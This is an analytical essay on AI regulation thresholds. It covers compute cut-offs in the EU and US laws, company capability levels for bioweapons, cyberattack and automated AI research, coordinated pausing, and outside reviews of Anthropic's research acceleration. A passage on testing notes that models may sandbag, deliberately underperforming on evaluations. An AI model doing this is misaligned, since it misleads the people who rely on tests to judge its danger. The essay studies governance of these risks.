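A threshold that covers too many models and misses too many capabilities is difficult to correct, because fixing one fault makes the other worse. Heim and Koessler concede that it is not obvious whether to raise or lower the threshold. Regulators have to lower it as methods improve if they want to keep covering the same capability, but raise it as training runs grow if they want to cover only the leading models.

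The two policies diverge quickly. Suppose a law starts with a threshold of 10^26, efficiency improves sixfold a year, and the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler report.

| Years after the law | Threshold that covers the same capability | Threshold that keeps pace with the largest runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
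| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

After three years, the second threshold is nearly 14,000 times the first. Slower progress would narrow the gap, but the two thresholds would still move in opposite directions. If a legislature leaves its threshold at 10^26, that threshold ends up between the other two and serves neither purpose well.

Most of the numbers in the table are also poor focal points, because few people would expect others to settle on a number like 2.8 × 10^24. Lawmakers could limit themselves to powers of ten, but if efficiency improved sixfold a year, they would have to lower the threshold tenfold about every 15 months to keep covering the same capability. Companies would struggle to plan around a threshold that changed so often, and each change would give them another chance to argue for a different number.

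One such argument took place in the United States in late 2026, over a draft federal bill that would have classed models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. That threshold was a tenth of the one in the state laws. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces an October post in which David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attributed the bill to Anthropic and asked whether 10^25 was "still the frontier". Sacks thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he expected this version to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

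Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal safety legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times the proposed threshold. He warned that compliance costs could give well-funded laboratories an advantage over smaller ones.

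Kaplan's disclosure four days later meant that most of the year's Claude models had used at most ten times the proposed threshold, and many considerably less. Sacks may still be right about the largest runs. But the two sides disagreed about where the frontier was as well as where to put the threshold, and only the developers had the figures that could settle where the frontier was. Anthropic also had an interest in the answer, since evidence that strong models need relatively little compute supports a lower threshold.

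This was a new bill rather than a revision of an existing law, and Sacks might have objected to it whatever number it used. Still, 10^25 was attacked even though it had precedent and was a round number. Existing practice in the United States was to use 10^26, so anyone proposing another number had to explain why it was better.

The exact threshold matters more to companies when it triggers heavier duties. A company that only has to publish a report may not care much whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26, but it will care a great deal if a model above the threshold needs permission for release. In June, Anthropic called for governments to have the authority to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*).

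### Who can change the number

The European Commission can change the AI Act's training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP by delegated act, without reopening the rest of the law. France and Germany pressed it to revise the number, but by April 2026 it had made no commitment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 and that it will take full effect in 2028. The amendments appear to have left the threshold in place.

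There was still no sign of a change to the threshold by late November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that on 16 November the Commission's AI Office gave the Act's Advisory Forum a review of technological developments, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The office would need such evidence to revise the threshold, but it could collect it for many other reasons.

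Raising the European threshold to 10^26 would match the American laws and shorten the list of models. Anthropic's disclosure makes that change harder to defend, because it would also remove the presumption from most of the Claude models released in 2026. The Commission could designate some of them individually, but it would have to make a case for each one, which the presumption was meant to avoid.

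California chose a more rigid arrangement. According to a California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025, SB 53's supporters made several concessions to its opponents, including dropping independent audits and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. The opponents may have feared that an official would extend the law to more companies. Removing that power was part of the bargain that got the law passed, so a later proposal to restore it would reopen the bargain.

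The California Department of Technology still has to advise the Legislature on who should be covered, and its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page sets out what it must consider. It has to prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before they start training and that outsiders can verify. Heim and Koessler claim almost the same advantages for compute. A test based on dangerous capabilities might identify the right models more accurately, but it would do badly on all three criteria. These criteria therefore favour keeping some kind of compute threshold, though they give much less guidance on what the number should be.

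California may instead make the threshold less important. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, along with a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. If the Legislature agreed, some duties would no longer depend on whether a model had passed 10^26 operations. But small companies that the threshold now exempts would then face those duties, and lawmakers would have to decide how demanding to make them.

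The regular reviews in the federal FRONTIER Act could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though the compute needed for a given capability falls as efficiency improves. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that compute falls by a factor of 36 in two years. An official could shorten a list that included too many models, but only Congress could extend the law to smaller models that had become dangerous.

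### Thresholds tied to the largest training run

Lawmakers could avoid repeated bargaining by agreeing on a formula instead of a number. Many countries already do this with income tax, raising tax thresholds in line with inflation. An AI law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. When someone completed a run of 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26.

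The one-tenth rule would keep the number of models manageable. Kumar and Manning forecast that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, whereas a fixed threshold would cover more new models each year. Hooker proposed instead that the threshold adjust automatically to a percentile of the models released that year. She also wanted regulators to combine compute with other measures in a risk index, so that a model trained with modest compute could still rank highly.

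Either formula would make it harder for developers to plan. A company might begin a run just above the threshold and finish below it because a rival had completed a larger one. The company also could not calculate the threshold if the rival kept its compute secret, and Anthropic's disclosure shows how far off public estimates can be. A regulator could solve most of these problems by collecting the figures confidentially and publishing one number each January for the year ahead. Companies would again have a fixed number to plan around, and the bargaining over how to calculate it would already be settled.

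Some developers could also influence the formula. One company could raise the threshold for everyone with a single very large training run, even if it produced a mediocre model. Hooker's percentile would also change if developers released many small models, so the law would have to specify which releases counted.

The more serious problem is that a relative threshold deals only with the growing number of models. It makes the loss of coverage worse, because it rises while the compute needed for any given capability falls. Suppose that the largest run, at 10^26 operations, is the first to reach some dangerous capability. The threshold is then 10^25. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year and efficiency improves by a factor g, the capability drops below the threshold after

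t = ln 10 / ln 4g

This takes about 11 months if g is 3 and about nine months if g is 6. Under a fixed threshold of 10^25, it would take 2.1 and 1.3 years, respectively. A relative threshold therefore suits a regulator who wants to examine the newest and largest models, but not one who wants to track a particular danger as it becomes cheaper to produce.

Heim and Koessler discuss effective compute, a measure aimed at this second problem. It adjusts a training total for the efficiency of the methods used, so a run of 2 × 10^25 operations with methods five times as efficient as some baseline would count as 10^26. Effective compute should track risk better than a plain count, but regulators would have to estimate the efficiency of methods that companies keep secret. Each company would also have a reason to argue for a lower multiplier, so regulators would be bargaining over every model instead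 of over one threshold.

A relative threshold also cannot serve as a ceiling, because a developer that trains the largest model yet raises the threshold by doing so. To stop the leading developers, a government or the developers themselves would have to set a limit that does not rise when someone exceeds it.

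## How developers and laws define capability levels

A capability level, unlike a compute threshold, does not become outdated as algorithms improve. If the level is defined as the ability to help a beginner make a biological weapon, a model with that ability has reached it whether its developer used 10^24 or 10^26 operations to train it. But someone has to define the ability precisely enough to test for it, and the leading developers have each written their own definition.

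### From a threat to a safeguard

Developers set out their capability levels, which they often call capability thresholds, in published safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body, describes how its members connect these levels to tests. They start with a threat, such as a terrorist with little scientific training who wants to release a known pathogen. With help from specialists, they work out what stops such a person today. If the main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, the developer tests whether new models can guide a beginner through laboratory work. Its policy states what safeguards it must apply if a model can.

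The easiest test is to compare a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model does consistently worse on biology questions, the developer can usually stop testing. Otherwise, the developer can test for the missing skill directly, or run a simulation in which beginners attempt a substantial part of the task, some with the model's help and some without.

Even after running a simulation, a developer has to judge what the results mean. Suppose 4 of 40 beginners succeed without the model and 10 of 40 succeed with it. The success rate rises from 10 to 25 per cent, but because the groups are small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase is about −1 to 31 percentage points. The model might have made no difference, or it might have quadrupled the success rate. A larger trial would narrow the range, but the developer would still have to decide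 how large an increase is dangerous.

The result also depends on what the people without the model may use. For biological weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares the model with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model slightly more helpful than those of 2023 could therefore be a big improvement over OpenAI's baseline but a small one over Anthropic's.

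OpenAI has two levels in each area, High and Critical, which correspond to a trigger and a ceiling in the terms used for compute thresholds. A model that reaches High needs safeguards against misuse before release and tight security during development. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Google DeepMind recommends a degree of security for each of its Critical Capability Levels. It also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached one of these levels. Anthropic used to publish the controls that future levels would require, but found this "overly rigid". It now focuses on what a developer should be able to argue, for example that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing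 the model.

### From biosafety levels to the EU's risk tiers

The idea of capability levels comes from microbiology, where American laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels depending on the organisms they handle. Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and it requires little beyond good laboratory practice. Level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola, and staff work in sealed suits or with sealed cabinets. A laboratory usually knows which level applies because it knows which organism it has ordered, but an AI developer has to find out what its model can do before it knows the level.

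Anthropic adapted the scheme in September 2023, in the first version of its policy. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the policy paired descriptions of dangerous abilities with required protections, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its framework. Google DeepMind (2024) published its own on 17 May 2024, with levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research.

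A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies jointly promised governments that they would each publish thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable without safeguards. If a company could not keep the risk below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The commitments were voluntary, and each company could choose its own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies with published policies and listed capability thresholds among the elements the policies shared.

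Lawmakers then built on the companies' work. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with models in the systemic-risk category must define measurable risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. California's SB 53 likewise requires large developers to explain how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.

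Neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies where a capability level should be set. Legislators fixed the number of operations that brings a developer under the law, but left the developer to describe which abilities matter. This was probably sensible in 2025, when there was no agreed test to write into a statute, but it means the laws encourage developers to set capability levels without leading them to set the same ones.

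A law's definition of a catastrophe can also differ from a company's. SB 53 covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory definition in its policy and handles legal requirements in separate documents. OpenAI now does much the same. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with legal duties and depends on the law's compute thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework does not.

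### Three companies' levels side by side

Most of the policies cover biological weapons, and many cover cyberattacks and AI systems that do AI research. The table compares the current levels in those areas, with the companies' own terms in quotation marks. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, and the company promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise its framework.

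| Area | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production": can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage | "High": gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | "CBRN uplift level 1": gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", adding expected harm "at severe scale" |
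| New biological weapons | "Novel chemical/biological weapons production": can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits their development | "Critical": enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or makes a regulated or new biological threat with no human help | No separate level |
| Cyberattack | No level | "High": "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | "Cyber uplift level 1": gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
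| More advanced cyberattack | No level | "Critical": develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended systems with no human help, or devises and carries out new attacks from a "high level desired goal" | No separate level |
| Faster AI research | Part of the level below | "High": equals giving each researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | "ML R&D acceleration level 1": has left AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
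| Automated AI research | "Automated R&D in key domains": could "fully substitute" for all the company's researchers and research engineers, or progress has reached "double the rate", plausibly because of automation | "Critical": a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new model generation in "1/5th the wall-clock time" needed in 2024, sustained for several months | "ML R&D automation level 1": could take over all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at "approximately comparable" cost |

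A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw its maker does not yet know about. "ML R&D" is machine learning research and development, and "uplift" is the extra help a model gives someone.

The companies agree most closely about known biological weapons. Anthropic gives a science undergraduate as an example of a potential attacker, and OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Google DeepMind describes the attacker by resources instead of training, so a model that helped only trained biologists with small budgets might reach Google DeepMind's level without reaching OpenAI's High.

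The names of the levels are more misleading than their descriptions. Google DeepMind calls its weapons level a "Critical Capability Level", but it is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical, because it covers help for ordinary attackers and does not require a new weapon. A diplomat who heard that both companies had a model at a "critical" level could easily think they had reported the same thing. Google DeepMind also has a lower "Tracked Capability Level" for help that could cause significant but not severe harm, which has no clear equivalent in the other two policies.

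The companies differ much more on cyberattack. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. An Anthropic model with the same ability would not cross any level in Anthropic's policy by that ability alone, because none of the levels is about cyberattack. Google DeepMind would presumably put such a model at Cyber uplift level 1, but it has no higher level to distinguish the model from a much weaker hacking tool. For that level, it recommends security somewhat above the second of five grades on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. It thinks stricter security would probably hold back innovation too much to be worthwhile, because defenders can use AI too.

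The companies' figures for AI research are not comparable. Anthropic illustrates its doubling with a baseline year in which developers use three times as much compute and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together equal a ninefold increase in compute. Doubling that rate of progress would produce a 9^2, or 81-fold, increase in a year. OpenAI's figure, five times the rate, would produce a 9^5, or about 59,000-fold, increase. If automation tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic would have crossed its level, but OpenAI would not have crossed Critical on speed alone. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether tripling counted as "substantially accelerating", which it probably does.

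The timing also differs. Anthropic's level applies if the company observes or expects a doubling, whereas OpenAI's speed test requires the faster pace to last for several months. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the test was met. Seven months at five times the 2024 pace would produce that much progress. OpenAI could act sooner because it has an earlier indicator, the superhuman research agent, but it gives no test for deciding when an agent is superhuman.

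The companies also differ on manipulation, which the table doesn't cover. Google DeepMind has an exploratory level for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic has no such level, and OpenAI handles persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework. But the EU's Code requires signatories to consider manipulation, and OpenAI includes it in the separate framework it wrote for regulators. Legal pressure seems to have made the companies' lists of subjects more similar, but not the capability levels they define.

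### How far the levels work as focal points

In Schelling's exercise, people win a prize only if they all write down the same limit on nuclear weapons. If safety staff at the three companies tried this for AI, they would probably write down the same subjects and the same general rule, that a model with a certain ability requires a certain safeguard. They would be unlikely to agree on the point at which the safeguard is required.

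Some of this agreement comes from copying, as it did with 10^26. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. It also credits Meta with informing the five criteria it uses to choose which dangers to track: a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A company that borrows another's structure can still set different levels within it.

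Two of the descriptions seem to be natural stopping places. One is the distinction between helping a novice and helping an expert, which Anthropic and OpenAI both use for biological weapons and which also appeared in Biden's 2023 order. The other is full automation of AI research, which all three companies describe in some form. "All of the research" is an end point, like a ban on all poison gas, so there is no need to argue about whether 60 per cent would be a better limit than 70. But stopping may also be hardest at this point, because a company with a fully automated research staff could quickly get far ahead of its rivals.

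Developers could not coordinate around a capability level, even one they all worded identically, if they could not tell when a rival had reached it. A company tests its own model and decides what the results mean, sometimes months before the public knows the model exists. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the policy for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* similarly objects that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 safety report with no external evaluators.

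That post proposes replacing OpenAI's description with a number. Development would halt when an independent body found that a model could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. This threshold would be easier to announce and compare than "superhuman research-scientist agent". But one month or a year would be just as memorable, and a model could reach the threshold through skills that have little to do with AI research. The result would also depend on which tasks the evaluators chose, so companies would first have to agree on the tasks.

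Some safeguards in these policies also depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security for a model if similar models are already available with less protection. It says its recommended security levels are effective only if the whole field applies them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

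Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for safety, it promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay its own work until it can. "Highly capable" here means that a model has reached the capability level Anthropic sets for automated AI research.

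In the two-developer game, these are promises to hold if the other developer holds. They protect a careful company from being the only one to stop, and give each company a reason to show its rivals that it is careful. But the outcome then depends on what companies believe about one another. If each company waits for strong evidence that the others are safe while keeping most of its own evidence secret, none of the promises takes effect.

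### What a level gains over a count of operations

Capability levels are most useful when a regulator or developer is choosing safeguards for a particular model, because the safeguards should match what that model can do. Capability tests can also account for post-training and for compute used to answer questions. Google DeepMind tries to give models suitable tools and extra computation during its tests, so that the results reflect what users could build with the models. It considers retesting when a later version has meaningful new abilities, which can happen without much change in total training compute.

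But a test can miss an ability that a determined user later finds. Evaluators may give a model poor instructions, or the model may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans either to find ways around sandbagging or to make a cautious estimate of the most the model could have done. This is a reasonable precaution for one company, but it adds another judgement to a result that rivals and foreign governments already can't check.

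Capability levels are therefore better for identifying danger, but outsiders can more easily verify that someone has crossed a compute threshold. This favours capability levels wherever an inspector can access the model and require safeguards. Capability levels alone are less suited to making competing developers stop, because the developers would have to trust one another's tests.

### Pausing together after a failed test

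One way to deal with this would be for several developers to act on a single test result. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out such a scheme in September 2023:

1. Developers or outside experts test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already in use and holds back related research.
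3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safety measures.
5. Work resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

In the weakest version of the scheme, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. They could also sign an agreement, hire the same auditor to test all their models, or be legally required to test and pause. Unlike a general moratorium, the scheme requires a pause only when a model fails a test, and each new failure starts another pause.

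A developer has less reason to hide a failed test if its rivals pause too, because it loses much less ground than it would by stopping alone. But the rivals would be stopping work because of a test they had not run on a model they had not seen, so they would want to know that the failure was real. The developer would still have a reason to avoid a rigorous test, since a failure would delay its best model.

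A shared auditor would help with both problems. It would apply the same test to every developer, and each would know that the others had received the same message. In this way the auditor would resemble McAdams's bystander directing traffic. It might also reduce the legal risk under competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output and which Alaga and Schuett regard as one of the main obstacles to the scheme.

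They do not define how dangerous an ability must be for a model to fail, or how similar another model must be for its developer to have to pause. They want the failure threshold to be very high, because a pause is so disruptive, but low enough to catch a truly dangerous model. In a survey they cite, 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that leading laboratories should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". This majority is less impressive than it looks, because each expert could have interpreted "sufficiently" differently.

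Developers would find it just as hard to agree on which models are similar. If a model with a new training method failed a test for cyberattack capability, a rival with an equally large model could argue that its own method was different. A developer far behind the leaders might have no similar model to pause and could catch up while others paused. The scheme gives developers a shared response when a model crosses a threshold, but they would still have to agree on what counts as crossing it.

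### Bans based on a model's traits

Most capability levels set by companies allow a developer to continue once it has the right safeguards. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would instead make superintelligent AI and AI systems with certain "precursor" traits illegal under federal law. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law.

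It makes sense to include precursors because a ban on superintelligence alone might take effect only after someone had built it, when it could be too late to enforce the ban. To prevent a system from existing, a law has to stop developers earlier, while the system's abilities are still incomplete.

Early stages of a dangerous ability can look a lot like an ordinary product. The magazine Reason objected in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The sponsors could answer that the bill should cover today's systems if they really are precursors, and a bill that also pauses advanced development is plainly meant to interrupt current work. The dispute is then whether existing systems are dangerous enough to justify the restrictions. But if the sponsors want to stop only future systems, a description that already fits products on sale is a serious drafting error.

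A ceiling below the current frontier is also a poor focal point for companies. Each would have to withdraw products it already sells, and any company that didn't would gain the customers of those that did. That incentive is large enough to put the developers back in a prisoner's dilemma, so the ceiling would need strong enforcement.

Company policies avoid covering existing products mainly by specifying a degree of capability, a type of attacker or a baseline for comparison in each description. A level defined as "can find software flaws" would cover many ordinary coding assistants, while OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to develop working exploits for many well-defended systems without human help. Legislators could borrow these qualifications, but each one would give companies something else to dispute, and misreading a ban would carry a far heavier penalty than misreading a company's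 own policy.

In November Casar called for the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement. This is closer to a difference in kind than one of degree, but AI already helps with AI research, so a statute would have to define how much help to prohibit. Anthropic has revised its own definition twice since February 2026 and admits that the level "has proven difficult to operationalize".

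One of the problems was deciding what to compare progress with. If AI research would otherwise have slowed to half its usual pace, but AI tools doubled its speed, progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without the tools but no faster than in the past. Anthropic decided in July that this case would not cross its level, because there could be a strong argument for expecting progress to continue at the same pace rather than accelerate. If a law banned recursive self-improvement without specifying the comparison, each developer would have to choose its own.

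## What happens when a model nears a capability level

In practice, tests can mostly no longer show that a model is below a capability level, although developers write the levels as if a test will one day show that a model has reached them. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 each applied the safeguards for a dangerous biological capability to a model without having shown that the model had it. In November 2026, Anthropic declared its capability level for AI research met, based on what it expected from future models.

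### The biological levels in 2025

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Having a good plan is still some way from having a weapon, and Anthropic did not conclude that the model had reached the capability level. But it could no longer rule that out, though it had done so for every earlier model.

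Anthropic's policy left the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. The company put Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and left the weaker Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. Classifiers, smaller models that screen conversations in real time, began blocking help with biological and similar weapons. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its servers, so that a thief would need much longer to copy the model's weights.

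OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as having High capability in biology. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests, monitored its conversations and suspended accounts that misused it.

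Both companies followed a stricter rule than their written levels by acting once they couldn't rule the level out. This is sensible when a false alarm blocks some harmless biology questions and a missed danger could kill thousands of people. *AI and Biological Risk* forecast that in late 2025 AI would become able to help novices acquire and deploy biological weapons. If that was about right, the companies acted some months early, which is the purpose of a precautionary rule.

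The two decisions came eight weeks apart, but the timing is weak evidence that the companies were coordinating. Rivals with similar models and tests would run into the same doubt at about the same time.

Applying safeguards on suspicion also gives a company less reason to find out when a model actually reaches the level, and the public may never learn. Declaring that a model has reached a level doesn't guarantee that the safeguards work, either. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and disclosing it meant downgrading a past verdict on chemical and biological risk.

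### The AI research level, from a survey to a forecast

Anthropic's 2025 policy had two levels for AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. By the time Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, most of its tests for the lower level were saturated, meaning that the model scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish it from a much better one. Anthropic relied on its staff's judgement instead. It would treat the model as below the level if most of them thought it could not replace a junior researcher and most said it sped up their own work less than threefold. Under that rule, Anthropic could treat the level as not reached even if 40 per cent of the staff thought the model could replace a junior researcher.

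The company again used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, where it argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but did not think the report adequately supported it. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 19 per cent slower. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially long before it automated all of it. In its updated review, METR noted that the report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see.

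Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. By then its best task-based tests for automated research were saturated too. The report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", below the doubling that defines Anthropic's capability level. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97, just under the doubling. The public wording would also have fitted a factor of 1.1, so readers of the public report could not have known how close the acceleration was to that level.

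METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low, but thought the public version understated the acceleration.

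METR published that review on 5 November with a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The study concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

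| How METR measured the change in pace | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The threshold of 2 falls inside the first two ranges, so the published evidence can't show whether Anthropic is above or below it. The estimate also depends on recent internal models that outsiders have never used, which raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace.

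Anthropic's level also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance explains about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared the assessment with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed that level. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and was writing in a personal capacity.

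Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it changed its position over two weeks of securities filings:

1. On 26 October it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
2. On 2 November it admitted that this had already occurred in the past, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It had not designated any current model as exceeding it.
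3. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that the new model had not met the threshold, but called this uncertain.
4. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. Anthropic had good reason not to wait for clearer data. A speedup in progress appears in benchmark trends only after researchers have built the better models, so a company that waits for the trend will make its safety decisions late.

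An expected crossing is harder for outsiders to check, though. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could read that Anthropic considered itself over the threshold, but not why.

### Tests that stop distinguishing between models

Saturated tests are also a problem for outside evaluators. The Decoder reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model able to complete tasks that take a skilled person more than 16 hours, a range in which METR considers its measurements unreliable. The tests could still show that a model was much more capable, but they were too imprecise for exact comparisons or for projecting a trend. By late November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)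 had reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

When models score badly on a capability test, evaluators can say with some confidence that they are below a given level. Once models score well, the test is saturated, and evaluators can't tell whether they are just short of the level or far past it. The evaluators then need harder tasks, which take longer to write and run. Until those tasks exist, the company has to act on suspicion or trust its staff's opinions.

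### How much compute a test allows

A test's result also depends on how long evaluators let the model work. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports how models' scores changed as it gave them increasingly large token budgets.

| Test | With a smaller budget | With a larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Length of cyber task that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time | About 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens | About 14 hours at 50 million |
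| The same measure for one recent model | About 40 minutes at 2.5 million | About 4 hours at 50 million |
| Software engineering benchmarks | Score at 1 million | About 25 per cent higher at 10 million |
| A simulated cyberattack that takes an expert about 20 hours | No model finishes below 30 million | At least one model finishes |

Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only when they had budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest and hardest ones first, and a model may fail only because the evaluators stopped too soon. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones. Among models from the previous year, the trend in task length was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference that large would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

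Extra compute does not help on every task. On a benchmark of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. Cyberattacks and AI research both involve a lot of such work.

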